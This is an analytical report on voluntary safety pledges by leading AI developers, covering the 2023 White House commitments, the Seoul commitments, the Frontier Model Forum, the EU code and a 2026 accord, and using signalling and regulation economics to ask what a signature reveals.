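# Safety pledges and competition among the leading AI developers

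## What have the leading AI companies promised together?

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made a series of joint public promises about safety. The promises are voluntary, and most came at the request of the White House in 2023, the British and South Korean governments in 2024, and the European Commission in 2025. Although the companies that signed compete for customers, researchers and computing power, they have promised in identical words to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and publish what the models can do and where they fail.

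A *shared pledge* is a public promise about safety that several competing companies sign in the same words. A *unilateral commitment* is a safety promise that one company makes alone and can therefore rewrite alone. The most important unilateral commitments are *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia, but not Apple.

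A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when companies signed the first shared pledge, but it stopped being one long ago. This change in status matters for what the first pledge covers.

### Eight promises to the White House

The first shared pledge consists of eight voluntary commitments to the White House (the *2023 commitments*), which companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023 (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability signed on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*,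 2023). Apple signed on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The original text, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the eight promises under safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies make two promises. The first is to "red-team" their models, meaning that testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests should cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination. The second is to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing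 so.

The companies make two security promises. The first is to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies promise to treat these weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme that detects insider threats. The second promise is to reward outsiders who report weaknesses.

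Four promises come under trust, and some are much firmer than others. Two are fairly concrete. The companies promised to mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them, and to publish a report with each significant new model on its capabilities, limits and safety tests. They also promised to prioritise research on societal risks, and to develop and deploy frontier AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. The last promise is so broad that any AI company still in business could probably claim to be keeping it.

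The whole document is similarly loose. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that it gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has kept a promise, so they had to divide the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score the signatories. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, also noted that the document has no enforcement or compliance mechanism.

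The commitments leave out some of the hardest questions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the companies never said how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models and most of the others had not, so the companies could probably agree on a common text only by leaving the question out. They also didn't say what they would do after a bad test result. A signatory could red-team a model, find something alarming, and release the model anyway without violating the first promise as written.

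Ee and O'Brien also found that the White House's summary of the promises was broader than the promises themselves. In the summary, the companies promise to tell users when content is AI-generated, but the detailed text covers only sound and images. It leaves out writing, which is most of what chatbots produce. The summary of the testing promise is also broader than the text. In the September announcement, the White House described testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release", but the text covers only major public releases of models within a defined scope.

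### Which models the 2023 commitments cover

Five of the eight promises apply only to models covered by the scope clause, which exists in two versions. Those five promises concern red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding outside reports, marking content, and public reporting.

Under the July version, those promises apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. All were already on the market, so the promises covered no product on sale on the day of signing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that a new model no better than GPT-4 would fall outside the commitments, as would systems narrower than GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023).

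How much the clause covers in later years depends on the word "current". If it means July 2023, the clause covers every later model stronger than GPT-4, whoever built it. If it means the moment of each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and a company has to run the tests only when it releases the most powerful model in the world. A developer that always stayed just behind the leader would then never have to run them. The text allows both readings, but the first is probably better, since a list of named models makes little sense as a description of a rising threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers also took the promises to begin with "the next generation" of models.

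In September the White House changed which models the promises cover. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies them to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. This suited the new group. Cohere's language models, for instance, trailed GPT-4, so under the July clause it could have kept releasing better models for some time without having to test them, whereas the September clause covered its next advance.

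The September version is stricter if both thresholds are fixed or both move, because a company's own best model is never stronger than the industry's best. But if the July threshold is fixed at GPT-4 and the September threshold moves with each company's products, the September clause can be the weaker of the two. A signatory could then release a cheaper model that is well beyond GPT-4 but slightly below its own flagship, without having to report on it. Such models are often the ones that most customers use.

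The September text is also softer in places. The companies now promise to red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and to attend to the listed dangers only where these are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. A new preamble states that companies in different positions have different responsibilities. These changes are reasonable for a group that included a design-software company (Adobe) and a data-labelling company (Scale AI), but they also give a signatory more room to argue that a given promise does not apply to it.

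When Apple signed in 2024, the White House did not specify in its fact sheet which of the two clauses applied. The difference mattered because Apple's own models were well short of the frontier. Apple would have had few obligations for its own models if the threshold was GPT-4, but it would have had to run tests and produce a report for each major advance if the threshold was its own previous best model.

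In both versions, the companies intend the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. President Biden's executive order on AI built on the commitments. His successor revoked the order, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the commitments themselves.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House round, 16 companies agreed to a second shared pledge at an international summit on AI in Seoul. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or *Seoul commitments*, addressed what a company should do when its tests find something dangerous. The list of signatories in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* was more international than the White House one. It included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation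 Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed its first shared pledge there. Apple and Nvidia did not sign.

The central promise is to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists what a framework must contain. Each company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without countermeasures, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also monitor how close its models are to the thresholds, describe how it will keep the risks below them, and plan what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

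That sentence is much stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments. However, each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but no outsider has to approve the threshold. The company can continue development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Seoul commitments are thus mainly a shared pledge that each company will write its own commitment, and the companies then chose different thresholds, tests and consequences.

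The Seoul text also lets companies revise their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the revision publicly. They may withhold details where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The Seoul text covers more models than the July 2023 clause because it applies to those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which includes a model that only equals the current leader.

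Some signatories had already done what the main promise required. Anthropic had had a framework since the previous September. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before, as Anna Makanju, its vice-president for global affairs, mentioned in her statement for the UK government's announcement. Others had to write a framework from scratch. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

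The list grew again on 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the update added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, three days later.

### An industry association and a European code

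Two further arrangements belong beside these pledges, although neither is quite the same kind of thing.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for frontier AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, five days after the first White House announcement, which included a request for such a body. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement, according to the timeline in the Forum's *Publications*. The timeline lists no later members, but it includes a March 2025 agreement on sharing information and a steady series of technical papers on red-teaming, thresholds and biological risk.

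The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They must also have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, have review processes that may lead them to delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. These criteria make the Forum more selective than the White House list, but its members judge applicants themselves, so membership is not an outside check.

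The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Unlike the other pledges, it is meant to help companies comply with a law, the EU's AI Act. A company that declines to sign must still obey the Act and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, demonstrate compliance by other means. Writing for Euronews, Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Apple nor Nvidia appears on the European Commission's signatory list.

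### Who signed what

The most recent shared pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the *2026 accord*) of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies, which *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* (IANS) lists as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the event but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

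The table sets nine companies against the five arrangements. Alphabet is Google's parent company, and the signatures in its row are Google's.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | EU code | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Alphabet | July 2023 | May 2024 | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | Founder | Signed | Signed |
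| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | Founder | Signed | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | Joined May 2024 | Signed | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Joined May 2024 | Declined | Signed |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | No | Not listed | Signed |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | No | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | Not listed | No |

Only OpenAI, Alphabet and Anthropic appear in every column. Apple appears in one, so it is a useful example of a company that mostly stays out, but a poor test of whether shared pledges in general change behaviour. Meta is missing from the European code because it refused it, while other large American developers accepted it. xAI's absence from the 2023 commitments is much less significant, because Musk announced the company only that month.

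### The same promise at different prices

The five main companies in this report earn money from AI in different ways. OpenAI builds frontier models and depends on them for its income. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges other businesses for access to its models. Alphabet also builds frontier models, the Gemini series, but gets most of its revenue from advertising. It uses Gemini to improve Search and its other products, and sells access to Gemini and other developers' models through Google Cloud.

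Meta also makes most of its money from advertising. It builds its own models, uses AI to keep people on Facebook and Instagram and to target ads, and gave away the weights of its Llama models. Amazon is mainly a host. Its cloud division rents out computing power and sells access to its own models and those of other developers, including Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor. Apple sells devices and services. It makes smaller models for its Apple Intelligence features and has turned to rivals for frontier capability, first to OpenAI's ChatGPT and later to Google's Gemini.

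Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for ignoring such differences. Their example is the promise to protect model weights, which makes little sense for a signatory that mostly does not develop models. Even among developers, the burden of keeping this promise varies. OpenAI would guard its weights without a pledge, because anyone who stole them would have its product. The promise covers only unreleased weights, so Meta had to protect a Llama model's weights only until it published them.

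The companies differ even more in what they would lose by keeping the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. If OpenAI shelved a flagship model, it would lose sales in its main business, probably to a rival that released something similar. Alphabet and Meta would fall behind in AI but keep their advertising income while they fixed the problem. Amazon could withhold its own model and keep selling access to Anthropic's. The Seoul text refers to companies' own frontier models, and it's unclear whether a host "deploys" a model that another company built. Apple never made this promise, and as a buyer it would mainly face a delay from its supplier if a model were held back.

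Nvidia is unusual among the other signatories because it publishes AI models but earns its money from the chips that nearly everyone else uses to train and run theirs. Withholding one of its own models would cost it very little, but it could lose an enormous amount of money if its customers all kept the same promise at the same time and trained less as a result.

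## When does signing a pledge tell outsiders anything?

An AI company's staff know which tests they ran on its models, how much time they had, and what managers did with the results. Customers and governments see only the product and whatever the company publishes. Every company wants to look responsible, whether or not it is, so outsiders learn nothing when one simply claims to be. They learn something from a signature on a shared pledge only if a careless company would have been less likely to sign.

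### Lessons from the job market

The standard account of when outsiders can learn something from an action comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Education is a signal in Spence's sense because applicants can choose to acquire it by spending money, time and effort.

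In Spence's numerical example, an employer can identify the more productive workers by checking only their education. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, and it doesn't change anyone's productivity. The employer pays 2 to workers with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − *y\**, compared with 1 for getting no education, and so won't meet it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, and so will meet it if *y\** is below 2. If the employer sets *y\** between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive then turns out to be true, so the employer has no reason to change the hiring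 rule.

Economists call this a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, both groups make the same choice and the employer can't tell them apart. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs the better workers less. If its cost and reward were the same for everyone, either all the applicants would acquire it or none would.

The education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive, and the employer learns from it only because productive workers are willing to get it and the others aren't. A safety pledge could likewise distinguish careful companies from careless ones without making any model safer, or make models safer without showing which companies are careful. Signalling can also leave productive workers worse off. If half the workers are productive and the education requirement is 1.5, a productive worker ends up with 1.25, but an employer who couldn't tell the workers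 apart would have paid everyone 1.5. For the same reason, a careful AI company might prefer that the pledge didn't exist.

The pledge also has to be easier to keep for companies that have the quality outsiders want to identify. Spence notes that a signal may work for some kinds of job and not for others, because education can be easy for people who are good at one thing and not another. A large company with an established security department can protect its model weights cheaply, however little it worries about biological weapons. If the main promises in a pledge are like that, outsiders will learn from the signatures which companies are large rather than which are concerned about safety.

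AI companies have one advantage over Spence's job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. OpenAI, for example, signed its first shared pledge in July 2023 and its latest in September 2026. A company that expects to make more pledges has a reason to keep its current one, provided that someone records whether it does.

### When talk is cheap

A developer gives up almost nothing by signing a document. A statement is cheap talk if making it leaves the speaker no worse off, whether it is true or false, but cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender never reports exactly what it knows, only a range within which the truth lies. The receiver learns more from these reports as the two parties' interests become more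 alike. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extremes: the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, and the receiver does no better than by ignoring the message if their interests are directly opposed. Game theorists call the second outcome babbling, the cheap-talk counterpart of pooling.

Some of the promises in shared pledges involve parties that want nearly the same thing. When one developer warns another about a new way to get round safeguards, both usually want the warning to be accurate, so information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum can work without any penalty for lying. Interests conflict more when a company tells a regulator whether its new model is safe enough to release, because the regulator wants an accurate report but the company also wants the sales. A developer that reveals only that a model falls below its "high" risk threshold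 is giving a range, much as the sender does in Crawford and Sobel's model, although it may also have security reasons for leaving out the details.

A company that publicly breaks a signed pledge may suffer for it, so the pledge isn't pure cheap talk either. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the standard theories as two ends of a continuum, from speakers who can lie freely to speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Where a pledge falls between them depends on how likely outsiders are to catch a breach and what happens if they do.

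### A worked example

Suppose that a company gains 10 if outsiders believe it is responsible. A careful company loses 4 by keeping the pledge, since it would do most of the testing anyway, and a careless one loses 25. If a company signs and then breaks the pledge, outsiders find out with probability *p*, and the company then loses 20. A company that doesn't sign neither gains nor loses anything.

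| Choice | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and keep the pledge | 6 | −15 |
| Sign and break it, *p* = 0.05 | 9 | 9 |
| Sign and break it, *p* = 0.6 | −2 | −2 |

If *p* is 0.05, the expected loss from a breach is 1 (0.05 × 20). Both companies sign and then break the pledge, even the careful one, which would lose 4 by keeping it. If *p* is 0.6, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the signature is worth. The careful company then signs and complies, while the careless one does not sign.

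More generally, let *V* be the value of being believed responsible, *c* and *C* the costs of compliance for the careful and the careless company, and *D* the damage from a discovered breach. The companies separate when

*c* < *V* < *C* and *V* < *pD*.

The requirement that *V* be less than *pD* means that the expected penalty must exceed the whole reward for seeming responsible, not just the cost of keeping the promise. In the example, *p* must be above 0.5. If the reward rose from 10 to 15, *p* would have to be above 0.75, and if it rose above 20, even certain detection would not stop the careless company from signing. So the more a government or customer offers signatories, the more checking the pledge needs.

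There is also a middle range of *p* in which both companies sign but only the careful one complies. If *p* is 0.3, for example, a breach costs 6 on average. The careful company keeps the pledge because compliance costs it only 4, while the careless company breaks it and still comes out 4 ahead. Outsiders can't tell the two apart by their signatures, even though only the careful company is running the tests it promised.

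This assumes the reward stays at 10 no matter who signs, but it wouldn't for long. Customers who notice that careless companies sign too will stop treating a signature as proof of care. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and the reward is proportional to the probability outsiders assign to a company being careful. If everyone signs, a signature leaves that probability at 50% and is worth at most 5.

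At *p* = 0.3, this is less than the average cost of a breach, so some careless companies drop out. As they leave, a signature becomes better evidence that a company is careful, and its value rises. Companies stop dropping out when a signature is worth 6, which happens when two-thirds of the careless companies still sign. A signatory then has a 60% chance of being careful, so outsiders learn only a little from the signature.

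At *p* = 0.05, the outcome depends on what people think of a company that refuses to sign. If they assume it is careless, a signature is still worth 5, and both kinds of company sign the pledge and break it. If they think no worse of it than of the others, a signature is worth nothing and no company has a reason to sign. Every company in the industry can therefore end up signing a pledge that none of them keeps, because each would look careless if it refused.

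Even when the costs allow separation, they don't guarantee it. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) includes a version of Spence's model in which a separating and a pooling outcome are both possible under the same costs and wages. For a safety pledge, this would mean that the careful company bears its cost of 4 only if it expects customers to distinguish signatories from others. If customers have never done so, it may not sign.

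The existing pledges probably have a low *p*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the White House and Seoul texts and three companies' safety frameworks. It found that the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Companies can do more than sign a pledge. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a promise about AI credible. The scheme comes from international relations, where James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguished four, based on whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

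| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can inspect |

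The worked example relies on tied hands, because the 20 is due only if the company breaks its promise and someone notices.

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Such a signal separates careful companies from careless ones only if the careless ones find it less worthwhile, either because they lose more by sending it or because they gain less from it. If two rich companies can each spend a hundred million dollars on a laboratory and get the same favourable headlines, outsiders can't tell from the laboratories which company is careful.

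CSET's treatment of testing facilities as a sunk cost is also debatable. In Quek's definition, a pure sunk cost makes the promise neither easier nor harder to keep. A testing laboratory makes it easier, since a company that has already paid for one can run the promised tests more cheaply. The money is wasted only if the company never uses the laboratory, so the laboratory looks more like a reducible cost.

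In December 2017, Quek tested whether 1,707 American adults responded differently to the four kinds of cost. Each read about a fictional country that threatened war over territory, and about how much making the threat cost the country (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale). They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. This is thin evidence about AI companies, because the participants judged invented threats of war and their ratings show what people believe, not whether they are right. Still, it suggests that the prospect of slight embarrassment does little to make a promise believable.

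### Two launches in 2023 and a delay in 2026

In their CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the scheme to decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a report on the model's risks and how it had tested for them. Researchers liked the system card, but the three judged it less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous research preview and had built it on GPT-3.5, a model that customers were already using. But ChatGPT's success alarmed the large technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

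Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The CSET report classed the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue that it could not recover later, and described it as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reportedly objected to it.

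The report is more persuasive about OpenAI than about Anthropic. A careful document about one model would understandably count for little beside a launch that made competitors hurry. A late release is harder to interpret, because the company may be short of computing power or just behind. Outsiders have to know that the product was ready and that the company held it back out of caution.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, reports that Anthropic issued a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release publicly. The company had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, so it gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare.

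A company loses sales by keeping its best model off the market, so doing this should be a strong signal. But Anthropic also got a great deal of attention for doing so. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) presented the view that the warnings were hype that would help the company corner the market. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that pass sensitive hacking requests to a weaker model. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* found that both companies' warnings were hard to reconcile with their launches.

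A careless company would also have held the model back if the publicity was worth more than the lost sales. But a two-month delay and a release with new safeguards are also what one would expect from a careful company that needed time to build them. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up and what its staff did during those two months.

Toner took a favourable view of a pause at OpenAI that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her argument that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Whether a pause is voluntary may not matter for safety itself, but it matters a lot for what outsiders can infer, because a careless company would also pause if it had no alternative. The same article listed four senior people in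 safety and ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI. CSET had warned that not all signals are intentional and that several signals sent together can contradict one another. Departures are hard for a company to stage, but people leave jobs for many reasons.

### What a careless company could copy

The table uses the four kinds of cost to compare what companies typically offer when they promise to be safe. Most of these offers involve more than one kind, so the table lists the main one.

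| Action | Main kind of cost | How a careless company could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Tied hands, if outsiders can detect and punish a breach | Sign, and rely on nobody checking |
| Published safety framework | Tied hands | Choose thresholds that its models won't reach soon, or rewrite them later |
| Audit contract | Instalment costs | Limit what the auditor may see |
| Delayed release | Instalment costs | Delay a product that was late anyway |

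A framework is somewhat better evidence than a signature. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but METR counted only 12 published frameworks, so some signatories had not taken that next step. But writing a framework takes little effort, and it is getting easier. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a paper on companies that exaggerate their use of AI, argues that generative AI has made sophisticated technical claims nearly as easy to produce for a company with nothing behind them as for one that is telling the truth. The paper is about claims made to investors, but a company could produce a safety document in the same way.

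A framework binds a company only for as long as the company leaves it unchanged. Anthropic's framework used to commit the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company rewrote the policy in 2026, arguing that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and regretted the loss of a record of treating broken commitments as damaging. The prospect of such criticism is supposed to deter a company from dropping its commitments, but Anthropic evidently decided to accept it.

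In the worked example, an audit contract raises *p* and is a greater burden for a careless company, which has more to repair or hide before the auditor arrives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims, so that companies no longer verify their own. But if the company decides which records the auditor may read, a careless company may be able to sign an audit contract almost as easily as a pledge.

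Even a signature that distinguishes between companies when they sign can become poor evidence later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the most useful analysis of this problem in recent work applying signalling theory to AI, although it is about states. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identify two obstacles.

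One is a "power shift", in which the cost of breaking a promise may look large today but trivial once the prize has grown. In the worked example with *p* at 0.6, a breach costs 12 on average. A careful company that signed when compliance cost 4 will break the pledge if compliance later costs 30 because it requires shelving the company's best product.

The other obstacle is a "type shift", in which the sender itself changes. If a government loses an election, or a company replaces its managers or takes on impatient investors, the earlier signature is evidence only about the people who were in charge at the time.

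Patell and Guest also give a reason for some optimism, which is that an adversary already unsure whether the danger is real may need only a little reassurance. A customer choosing between two suppliers has an even easier task, since it only has to know which is more likely to be careful.

### What a refusal reveals

When *p* is 0.6 in the example, the company that stays out is the careless one. In practice, a missing signature is much harder to interpret. The company may object to one clause, the pledge may not suit its business, or the organisers may not have invited it.

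A company may even refuse to sign because it takes promises seriously. If keeping an ill-fitting pledge would cost 12, a company that never breaks its word would lose 2 by signing, so it refuses. If *p* is 0.05, the careless company signs, breaks the pledge and gains 9. A customer who treats refusal as a sign of carelessness would then misjudge both companies.

According to a well-known argument, a company's silence should count against it when it could prove the facts in question. If all companies could prove their test results, the company with the best results would publish them. The next best would then publish its own to avoid being confused with those below it, and so on, until only the worst kept quiet. Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets in which buyers cannot see how good an AI system is, points out that unravelling is often incomplete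 in practice. AI suppliers can publish their favourable results and under-report limitations and safety risks. The argument applies even less well to pledges, because they concern future behaviour, which nobody can prove in advance.

Mistaken beliefs about companies that refuse to sign may also last a long time. Spence noticed that if a group of applicants stays out of a market, employers receive no data that could correct their opinion of that group. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 commitments, they scored only the companies that had signed, so their scores can't show whether other companies behaved any worse.

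A refusal tells outsiders more when companies can sign part of the pledge or when the company has a record on other pledges. xAI accepted only the safety chapter of the EU's code, which at least narrows down what it objects to. Microsoft is missing only from the 2026 accord, and that one absence is weak evidence that it is careless about safety.

### Pledges that matter without informing anyone

One could argue that a pledge is mainly useful because its text can affect what companies do, even if outsiders learn nothing from the signatures. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing can point to a public promise with the chief executive's name on it. Critics can measure companies against the pledge, as Wang and colleagues did. The pledge may also make safety frameworks the norm, so that companies without one have to explain themselves.

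The objection is at least partly right. In the middle range of the worked example, a pledge can affect behaviour when everyone signs it, because the careful company complies even though its signature proves nothing. Safety frameworks also spread from one company to twelve in little more than two years, which fits the objection. METR's December 2025 survey refers to the EU code and to a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, so legislators and officials had by then begun to deal with the same subject.

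The numbers don't show how much of this was due to the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before they signed, and other companies might have written them anyway as their models improved. There is even less evidence about how engineers use the promise in arguments, since those arguments take place inside companies.

A standard that critics can hold a company to also makes its signature more informative over time. Anyone trying to show that a company broke its promise needs the promise to be specific, so *p* stays low unless the text is clear.

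A pledge that works well as a norm tends to work badly as a signal. The norm is strongest when every company has signed, but outsiders learn most from a signature when the pledge is too demanding for some companies to sign. A government that persuades the whole industry to sign may well have improved the industry's behaviour. To learn which companies are careful, it will also have to ask them for something more demanding, such as access for an auditor they did not choose.

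## What do companies gain from governments by signing?

Customers can reward a company for signing a safety pledge only by buying from it. A government, by contrast, can put off a law that would have cost the company far more than the pledge, let the company draft the rules, or treat it as a partner instead of an opponent. Economists who studied pollution in the 1990s explained how companies trade promises for delays in legislation, and their account fits the 2026 accord fairly well.

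### How a promise can take the place of a law

Economists use *pre-emption by self-regulation* to mean acting voluntarily so that legislators pass a weaker law, a later law or none. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out the basic bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator asks a polluter to clean up voluntarily, and if the two can't agree, the legislature may or may not impose a standard. The polluter will therefore agree to any clean-up that costs less than the standard's cost multiplied by the chance that the legislature imposes it.

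The regulator makes a similar calculation and accepts any clean-up worth at least as much as the chance of getting a law. Voluntary clean-up is usually cheaper, because the polluter can choose its own methods and nobody has to draft and enforce a law, so there is normally a deal that both sides prefer to waiting. How much clean-up the public gets depends on how likely the law is and which side has more bargaining power. A polluter that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer the least that the regulator would accept.

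Companies have much less reason to promise anything expensive without a credible threat of law. Suppose a safety law would cost the AI industry 100 and Congress has a 40% chance of passing it, so the expected cost is 40. If a voluntary promise lowers the chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to 10, and the promise is worth up to 30 to the companies. If it costs them 5 to keep, they come out 25 ahead. But if the chance of a law was only 4% and the promise lowers it to 1%, the promise is worth just 3, and the companies would not pay 5 for it.

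The public can lose from this exchange even if the companies keep their word. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public, and the promise is worth 10 for as long as there is no law. Without the promise, the public can expect 40 (0.4 × 100). With it, the public can expect 19, made up of 10 from the remaining chance of a law (0.1 × 100) and 9 from the promise (0.9 × 10). To leave the public no worse off, the promise would have to be worth at least a third as much as the law.

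A well-informed regulator would refuse that deal, but companies may be able to prevent a law without anyone's consent. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model companies that first decide how much pollution to clean up. Citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If the companies have already done enough, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies lobbying for it. The companies can therefore stop well short of what the law would have required.

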